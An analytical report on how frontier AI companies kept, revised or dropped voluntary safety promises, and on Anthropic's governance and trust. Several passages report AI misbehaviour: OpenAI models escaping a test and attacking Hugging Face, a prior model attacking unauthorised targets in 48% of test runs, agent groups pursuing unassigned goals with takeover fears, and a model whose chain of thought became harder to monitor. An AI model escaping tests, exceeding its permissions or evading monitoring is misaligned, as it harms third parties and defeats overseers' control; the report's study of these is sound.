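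The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency would each normally triple in a year, the combined gain would be ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. In July the company added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI dramatically sped up research but other factors kept the overall pace steady. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current.

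### Anthropic's reasons

Keeping the promise could have increased the total danger from AI. If one of Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold for which nobody had adequate safeguards, Anthropic would have paused while its competitors carried on. Companies with weaker protections would then have developed the same dangerous abilities a little later. Anthropic would meanwhile have lost revenue, influence and access to the strongest models, which it needs for safety research.

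In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were also ambiguous. More powerful models also came out before such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but it could hardly persuade governments and rivals to act on evidence that it found inconclusive.

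Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in by the time the thresholds mattered. Some jurisdictions, including California and the European Union, started to require safety frameworks, but US federal politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it said that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

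Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration could trigger huge costs or even a pause. By discouraging honest measurement, such a promise may leave outsiders knowing less about the risks.

The competition argument is strong, and Williams and Freund largely accept it. But Anthropic could also have made it in 2023, when it already had rivals and could foresee that some would be less careful. The difference by 2026 was the prospect of regulation. By Anthropic's own reasoning, it should therefore have been campaigning hard for binding rules, and Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that its efforts fell short of that. In June, after their criticism, Amodei called for mandatory testing, which partly answers it.

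Anthropic's evidence that some safeguards are beyond any single company is weaker than it looks. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called SL5, the highest of its security levels, "currently not possible". But the level Anthropic moved into its recommendations for the industry was roughly SL4. RAND's statement about SL5 does not establish that SL4 is too expensive for one company, though it may be.

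### The mast

One long-standing critic of Anthropic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had compared the policy to Odysseus having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, however much he wanted to. The critic had been asking about the older, unwritten promise not to push the frontier of AI forward. The employees reportedly contrasted that vague promise with the policy, which they called an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

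This testimony rests on a critic's memory, and the critic does not say who spoke or when. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was making a commitment it could not later drop, and that the company was responsible for that impression. He had no obvious reason to admit this if it was untrue. The critic said that Karnofsky himself had always been clear and reasonable about the matter. Another participant disputed that, quoting a report in which Karnofsky had described such policies as promises to delay AI development "if needed". Karnofsky replied that he had generally mentioned escape clauses in his writing and had treated the policies as a route to regulation.

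Critics also objected to Anthropic's description of the policy as a living document. They had expected the company to adjust particular safeguards as it learned more, and they thought removing the link between dangerous abilities and a pause defeated the policy's purpose. Some said people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky answered that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what or who had relied on it.

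Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite negatively at first, then more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They preferred an honest withdrawal to Anthropic keeping its word and falling behind, or using the exception and then having a reason to understate how much its models added to the danger. But they also think Anthropic let people wrongly believe the promise was binding.

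Whether version 3.0 broke a promise depends on whether one means the written promise or the spoken one. Anthropic had the right to amend the written promise. It also never announced that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, so on the public record that promise was still untested when the company withdrew it. If employees did describe the policy as tying the company to a mast, they were saying that the company could not release itself, and it later did. The footnote is a poor defence, because someone who has just heard an assurance from an employee has little reason to look for exceptions.

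### Approval, notice and cost

The board had to approve the rewrite, assuming the previous approval rule matched the one in version 3.0. The trustees had to be consulted but could not veto it. Neither the policy nor the announcement records how the board voted or what the trustees advised. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone resisted, which would help show how independent the two bodies are.

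Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy on the day it took effect, as its rules allow. It gave no earlier public notice, so critics could respond only after the decision was final. Customers, governments and the public have no vote, comment period or appeal under the policy. Employees can report breaches of the rules but have no say in changing them. The policy also sets no penalty for withdrawing a promise.

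The damage to Anthropic was therefore mostly to its reputation, and it seems to have been modest. Some people lost trust in the company's other commitments, although its framework still ranked first in the AI Safety Index that summer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found in the company's October prospectus for its public share sale that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Investors had clearly not abandoned it, although it might have raised more if it had kept the old promise.

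In terms of Patell and Guest's model, the penalty for abandoning this promise was far smaller than the gain. The promise did have some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it built better filters for dangerous requests because it had to comply with ASL-3, and the filters remained in use after the promise ended. The policy seems to have influenced the company most where the burden of complying was manageable.

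### A threshold met, and a different kind of pause

The new policy was itself tested in November 2026. Anthropic had reported in August that AI progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed. This supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguity, since even reviewers who had seen the private report could not settle whether the threshold had been crossed.

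On 10 November Anthropic told US securities regulators in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on the models it already had. Anthropic did not say in the filing which models it had in mind or when it expected them. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

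When Anthropic reaches the threshold, it must pursue its security projects, log and monitor all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and report on the results, but it does not have to pause. It would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no rival was close behind, or strong evidence that every close rival had contained the risk and Anthropic's own precautions fell short of theirs. Outsiders cannot see what evidence the company has on either point.

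On 30 November, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Unlike the 2023 promise, this decision does not cover training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wanted AI development to slow down but still called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He believed that AI could be built safely and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 promise depended on tests and safeguards that outsiders could at least partly examine.

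### What the leaders may have intended

The rewrite is strong evidence that by 2026 Anthropic's leaders did not feel bound by a promise to pause whatever their rivals did. The wider exception of 2024 suggests that they had reached this view well before most outsiders noticed. It is much harder to tell whether they ever felt bound by it. They would have rewritten the policy if they meant the promise in 2023 and later found the competition argument convincing, but also if they made the promise while it required little of them, enjoyed the trust it brought, and dropped it as their models approached the thresholds.

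The financial motive doesn't show whether the leaders were sincere either. Critics noted that the people who made the decision stood to gain from a stock-market listing. Mowshowitz also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own AI research, which the most contested threshold was meant to catch. Both considerations give the leaders a reason to prefer a weaker policy, but sincere leaders who thought the world was safer with Anthropic at the frontier would have had the same reason.

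Leaders interested only in appearances could have kept the promise, defined the higher safety levels loosely and announced that they had complied. Anthropic instead gave up the promise in public and took the criticism. But it also narrowed the security standard just before applying it, and left the wider exception out of its list of notable changes. In doing so, it acted like a company that makes its rules fit what it can do, whether or not its leaders see it that way.

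The November pause could eventually become stronger evidence of what Anthropic's leaders intend. So far the company has given up little, because it had released its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, only three weeks earlier, and companies often wait longer than that between releases. The pause will become a bigger sacrifice if a competitor releases a clearly better model and customers begin to leave. Leaders who cared only about revenue would be unlikely to keep holding back their next model at that point.

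## Other promises kept, revised or dropped under commercial pressure

Anthropic logged the changes to its promise to pause, which made them fairly easy to follow. For most other promises, outsiders have had to rely on press reports and former employees, and compare documents themselves. In each case they need to know what the company promised, what pressure it was under, who decided, how the public found out, what was lost as a result and what happened next.

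### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. OpenAI's product teams also wanted this computing power, which companies use to train and run models, so giving a fifth of it to safety research would have been a real sacrifice.

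Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% of compute, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The report cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

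Nobody could have found the shortfall from public documents, because OpenAI never published how much compute it had secured or how it would count the 20%. Even Fortune's sources were unsure whether the team was due an equal amount each year or most of it at the end. The promise also covered only the compute secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it would owe the team 20, or five a year spread evenly over four years. Once the company was using 1,000 units a year, it could keep its promise by giving the team 0.5% of them.

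The evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge is good, since Leike gave part of it under his own name. The company lost respected researchers as a result, including Leike, who went to Anthropic. But no customer, investor or regulator had any right to demand the missing compute. The pledge looked like a costly signal when OpenAI made it, and the company got credit for it even though outsiders could not check whether it was providing the compute.

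### OpenAI's two frameworks

The Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, is OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks, and the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision. In the latest revision, in April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had added a similar exception six months earlier.

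On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws, including California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two documents and found that several clauses in the first had no equivalent in the second.

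| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches Critical | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such duty |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and on stress tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges the risk | The Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice | The group has no such assigned responsibility |
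| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly outside its scope |

OpenAI can face penalties in California for not following the second document, but not for breaking clauses that appear only in the first. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework is "watered-down" and casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to everything the framework omits.

That conclusion is too strong, because OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, with internal practices that go beyond the law, and it withdrew none of the clauses in the table. A company can reasonably promise a regulator the minimum and do more. Anthropic also wrote a thin document for California and kept a fuller voluntary policy beside it. Outsiders can still see from the division which promises each company was willing to let a court enforce. OpenAI could later drop the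 others without breaking the law.

Legal caution was probably a stronger pressure here than competition, though OpenAI has not explained who chose the clauses or why. It announced the new document, but readers had to compare the two texts to see what was missing. The choice has not visibly hurt the company.

The older framework is also out of date. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year and possibly update it. By September 2026 the text was 17 months old and still described the company as it was before the restructuring. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because it could have reviewed the text without changing it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which applies the framework, in July 2026, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists.

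### Google's weapons pledge and a late safety report

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

Google removed that list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, justified the change in a blog post by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014, so either he had changed his mind or he had less influence than before.

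The blog post dealt mainly with Google's progress on responsible AI. Journalists compared the old and new pages and reported that the list was missing. Some employees objected, but Google suffered no known commercial harm. Five months later the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The old list did not forbid all military work, so Google's contract does not prove that it dropped the pledge to get the work.

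Google made a smaller promise in 2023, when it told the White House it would publish a safety report on each significant new model. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without one. It published a short report 22 days later, which critics found sparse, and a fuller version at the end of April.

Google argued that the March release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation with the finished product. But the public could already use the model, and the promised documentation was meant to inform them about its risks. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments from the Seoul summit. Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, only after the release.

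Competition probably explains the hurry, since rivals were launching models every few weeks. Google has not disclosed who decided to release the model before the report was ready. Outsiders could see without a leak that the report was missing. Google eventually published it, and the delay's only consequence for the company was some bad publicity.

### xAI's second deadline

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Seoul pledge and produced only a draft framework by the deadline of February 2025. It restricted even this draft to future models that it was not yet developing. It also promised to publish a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May.

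The Midas Project noticed when that day passed without a new version. In July, with the framework still overdue, xAI released its next major model, Grok 4, and, like Google, received its Pentagon contract. It published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months after its own deadline. The company was trying to catch up with older rivals, and a safety document would have brought in no customers. It did not say publicly who had let the deadline pass.

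The case is minor, but the evidence is unusually clear because xAI set the deadline itself and it was easy to tell whether the company had kept its promise. The breach still had no known consequence beyond criticism.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic came under much heavier pressure over its contract with the Pentagon. The company barred customers from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

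Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" accept. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said it had the same two limits but accepted the language about lawful purposes, which Anthropic had thought too weak to protect those limits.

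The public learned of the dispute through press reports, then through statements from both sides. Amodei spoke for Anthropic, and outsiders don't know what part the board played. The contract was worth at most $200 million. The designation barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic's executives told a court that it could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

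Anthropic challenged two government designations under different laws, with opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. As of mid-November the September ruling still stood.

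This is the strongest known case of a frontier AI company accepting losses to keep a promise. Anthropic knew about the threatened punishment before it refused, and the government was able to carry it out. A leader who cared only about revenue might still have refused, because many employees and customers admired the decision. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart that weekend. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, which suggests that the losses were bearable. But Amodei could not have counted on that growth in February.

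The promise was narrower than some admirers assumed. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not reject such weapons in principle, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability. Anthropic could therefore lift that limit later without contradicting him.

On 24 February, two days before Amodei's refusal, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The same leaders gave up a promise that might have stopped their main business and kept one that lost them a customer. Both decisions fit Anthropic's stated belief that it does more good by staying at the frontier, but they would also fit a company that protects its principles whenever it can survive the consequences.

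### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced a test of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when early results for Astra, its next major model, were so strong that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. As Constantin explained in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hard targets given only a broad goal. No earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond High.

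On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also stopped other work on Astra and cyber research until it could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

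Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that there was "an incredible feeling of urgency" to improve the sector's safeguards and prepare for similar models from other developers. Delay gave those developers time to catch up, so OpenAI was under commercial pressure not to wait. But it also had a reason to look careful, because some of its models had recently escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

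OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its safety report for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated 3 September. The first organisations got access at launch, and paying users got it over the following days. The table compares what OpenAI had promised with what outsiders can establish about the release.

| Promised safeguard | Position at release | Who can confirm it |
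|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environments, with limits on network and tool access | OpenAI had held back work that fell short of its new standard | Only OpenAI |
| Stronger protection for the model's weights | OpenAI listed it among its measures | Only OpenAI |
| Monitoring of Astra when it uses tools | In force since 7 August; it can stop a task | Mostly OpenAI, though users see the interruptions |
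| Testing by governments and safety groups | The system card has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a research organisation | The assessors |
| Restricted access to the strongest cyber features | Only a small group of testers had them | Users can test the limits |
| A written standard for Critical safeguards | Missing from the Preparedness Framework | Anyone who reads it |

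By OpenAI's own account, most of the practical safeguards were therefore in place, and outsiders can confirm some of them, but the written standard was still missing. OpenAI had left the standard out of the framework in 2025 on the understanding that it would add it before any model reached Critical. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising measures when it needed them. Without a standard, an outsider could check that a safeguard existed but had nothing to compare it with.

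OpenAI's new monitoring system uses classifiers that examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI also monitors models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, listed an expansion of chain-of-thought monitoring among the company's new safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed in the system card that Astra's chain of thought had become substantially harder to monitor, as InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes. OpenAI kept its promise to monitor more, but it released a model on which one of its monitoring methods worked less well.

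*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, describes a new test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would attack targets it had no permission to touch. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. It built the test in response to the Hugging Face attack, so the result shows improvement on a known problem but may reveal little about unfamiliar ones.

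It is harder to tell whether OpenAI fully kept its promise to stop. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model, and OpenAI partially paused. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before confirming the rating and without having written the missing standard. OpenAI has not made clear whether that run counted as further development of Astra.

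OpenAI lost training time to the pause, and the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute that a run needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, and that the limits would stop some defenders from fixing flaws, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

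Still, Astra came out less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown. The company might have needed much of that time for testing anyway, and the Hugging Face attack had made a careless launch risky for its business. The episode is good evidence that the framework can change what OpenAI does for a few weeks, but little evidence of what the company would do if the safeguards took a year.

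### Promises to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to improve AI models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. Leaders of other large AI companies backed the call within days, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

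Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first step. Amodei wrote that the second might be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

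Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A sceptic could object that the plan commits Anthropic to little until everyone else agrees. Mowshowitz drew that conclusion from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, which he thought played down the company's willingness to pay for safety. But Anthropic's argument against pausing alone applies here too, and Amodei has at least been open about which part of the plan depends on others.

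Sam Altman made a broader, less detailed promise. He told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI had already slowed down on its own and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). The first claim is true, given what OpenAI did in August. But the promise to slow down again has no trigger, minimum length or deadline, so OpenAI could keep it with another two-week pause or put it off indefinitely without breaking it.

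Altman also told the Council that companies should not train models unless they can make a strong case that people will stay in control of them. Five days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. It described full safety cases (detailed arguments backed by evidence) as an aspiration and said that OpenAI was still working on a framework. If OpenAI makes such documentation a rule and publishes the dates, outsiders will be able to check whether a document existed before each run.

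| Statement | What the company undertakes alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September: outside evaluators inside the company | Anthropic admits them | Governments requiring rivals to do the same |
| Amodei, September: a slower pace | Nothing specific | Agreement among companies, with government support, then among countries |
| Altman, September: slowing down again | An unspecified slowdown at an unspecified time | Nothing |
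| Altman, September: common standards | Nothing specific | Governments and other developers |
| OpenAI, September: safety documents before training | Early guidelines and work on a framework | Any requirement on the industry |
| Amodei, November: five principles for legislation | First steps towards following them voluntarily | A law |

By November Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators. Amodei then proposed legislation on risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He called Anthropic's own measures first steps that it hoped to formalise, so the company can change them until it does.

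On 30 November, Anthropic decided to hold back new advanced models without waiting for rivals. This went further than one would expect from Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.

### The cases side by side

| Promise | Pressure | Who decided | How outsiders found out | Known cost to the company | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of compute for alignment | Competing demand for chips | OpenAI's leaders | Press sources and a resignation | Lost researchers | OpenAI dissolved the team |
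| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework clauses | Probably legal exposure | Not disclosed | Comparison of two documents | None | The clauses stayed, without legal backing |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Military demand and international competition | Google's executives | A blog post and changed web page | Staff criticism | A Pentagon contract |
| Google: safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | A race to release models | Not disclosed | The report was visibly missing | Bad publicity | A report 22 days late |
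| xAI: revised framework by May 2025 | Catching up with rivals | Not disclosed | A watchdog tracked the date | Bad publicity | Publication in August |
| Anthropic: limits on military use | Government threats | Amodei, publicly | Press reports and company statements | Government business and a damaging designation | The limits stayed; litigation continues |
| OpenAI: safeguards for a Critical model | Rivals and its own recent incident | OpenAI; the board's part is unclear | Company announcements | Weeks of training and extra compute | Release with most safeguards but no written standard |

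No company that dropped or delayed a promise is known to have paid a financial penalty. Anthropic received the heaviest punishment, and it was for keeping a promise. Leaders who watched these cases would learn that breaking a voluntary promise usually does a company little harm, so sincerity or staff pressure has to supply much of the motivation to keep one that penalties would supply elsewhere.

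Google and Anthropic both wanted military business, but Google removed its limits before any known ultimatum, while Anthropic kept its limits after receiving one. Pressure alone therefore does not explain what the companies did. Outsiders can learn more about the two companies' leaders from this comparison than from either company's statement of principles, though the comparison covers only one subject.

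Precise wording made breaches easier to prove but did not prevent them. xAI missed a deadline it had set itself, and anyone could see that. OpenAI's 20% pledge looked just as precise, but without a published total, outsiders couldn't see the shortfall until insiders talked. The two promises that companies largely kept at a cost both concerned situations that had already arisen and that journalists or governments were watching. Two cases are too few to show that this attention was why the companies kept them.

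These cases are a poor sample because they all became public. Companies announce their own sacrifices, as OpenAI did with Astra, while broken promises about internal matters may become known only if an employee speaks up. The true record could therefore be worse than the table suggests. It could also be better, since journalists have little reason to report that a company met a routine deadline.

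A promise can also appear to be kept only because nothing has tested it. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, commits the company to stop competing with any other careful project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI has never said that a rival met this condition. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the commitment and to explain how it has prepared for it.

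## Reading a charter: who can appoint, remove and overrule whom

In three of those seven cases, the company never disclosed who made the decision. A company's legal documents won't settle that either, but they show who had the power to decide, who could have dismissed that person and who could have rewritten the rules. The most important document is the certificate of incorporation, or charter, which creates the company and sets out the rights attached to each kind of share. (OpenAI's 2018 charter is a statement of principles and gives nobody a vote.)

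### What to obtain and what to look for

Most of the largest US companies are incorporated in Delaware. Companies incorporated there file their charters with the state, and anyone can order a copy, even if the company is private. Agreements among stockholders, or between a company and a trust, usually stay private until the company lists its shares. It must then file its charter and its most important contracts, and publish a prospectus, which carries legal liability for false statements. Details can change between the first draft of the prospectus and the final version, so an outsider should use the final one. Later changes will appear in the proxy statement, which a listed company sends stockholders before each annual meeting.

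With these documents in hand, an outsider can work through five questions.

1. Who appoints the directors? Count the seats that each group fills, and then count how many of those seats have someone in them.
2. Who can remove directors? A body that can appoint them but not remove them has little hold on them afterwards.
3. Who can amend these rules? Look for the charter's article on amendments, for any clause that converts or cancels a class of shares, and for agreements outside the charter that bind the overseers.
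4. Who can sue if the directors ignore their duties, and how much stock must they own?
5. Who pays the overseers, and do they own shares in the company?

The power to amend the charter matters most, because whoever holds it can change who appoints, removes and overrules whom. Anthropic has the most elaborate governance arrangements of any frontier AI company, so it is a good test of this method.

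### Anthropic's trust and its empty seat

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. Anthropic created a new kind of share, Class T, for the trust alone. Class T shares carry no claim on profits, but they let the trust elect and remove some of the directors.

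The trust's power was to grow in stages, tied to dates and fundraising, until it elected a majority of the board. Anthropic promised this would happen by September 2027. Time magazine reported in May 2024 that the trust could fill one of the five seats at the time, two from July and three from November.

The trust used these rights slowly. It elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in May 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's record, answered "kinda" when considering whether it elects a majority as promised. The majority came more than a year before Anthropic's own deadline, but about 17 months after the trust apparently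 gained the right to fill a third seat out of five. The trust's appointees were therefore not yet a majority when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

The trust lost its majority when Kreps left the board in May, and it had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left six directors: three from the trust, Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by holders of common stock, and one elected by investors. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months, the three directors from outside the trust could have won most votes by voting together, even though the trust had a right to four of the seven seats. The charter alone would not have shown a reader that one of those seats was empty.

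The trustees have also changed. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four, with one seat empty: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Only Shah was among the original five. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety, and the trustees' backgrounds support that. They might be very good at noticing that managers are misleading the board, but they would probably need help to judge whether a safety test was any good.

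Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and must notify the board's nominating committee of new appointments. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. Most listed companies must keep executives off their nominating committees, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. The notice doesn't give Amodei a veto, but it lets her learn in advance who may join the body that is supposed to check the founders. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier pointed out that the founders also helped choose the first trustees, and called the arrangement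 "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character.

Trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly. An outsider should also check who sets their fees and whether they can hire their own lawyers and technical advisers without the company's permission. The financial interests of the directors they elect should be checked separately. Listed companies usually pay outside directors partly in shares, so even trustees with no financial stake may elect directors who gain whenever the share price rises.

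### The stockholder override

Anthropic said in 2023 that large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe and said the required majorities would increase as the trust gained power, but it did not publish the numbers. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that without them, Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If three or four investors together held enough votes, they could end the trust at a single meeting.

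Another post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, gives some of the numbers in the charter Anthropic had as a private company. Stockholders could approve a change to the trust either by separate majorities in several classes of stock, including 75% of the votes of most preferred shares (the kind that investors in private companies usually hold), or by 85% of all votes, excluding the trust's own. Amending the charter also required the agreement of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so once the trust had elected three, an amendment it opposed would have needed the votes of at least two of the directors it had chosen.

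This protection was stronger than critics had feared, but it covered only changes to the charter. The trust also has its own agreement, which might contain another way to override it. When loops read the charter as amended in September 2026, it no longer had any clause that let stockholders override the trust, and turning Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. On its own, the charter made the trust look almost impossible to override. Yet Fortune (2026) had reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. The trust had apparently also joined a voting agreement, likewise unpublished, that could in principle restrict its choice of directors.

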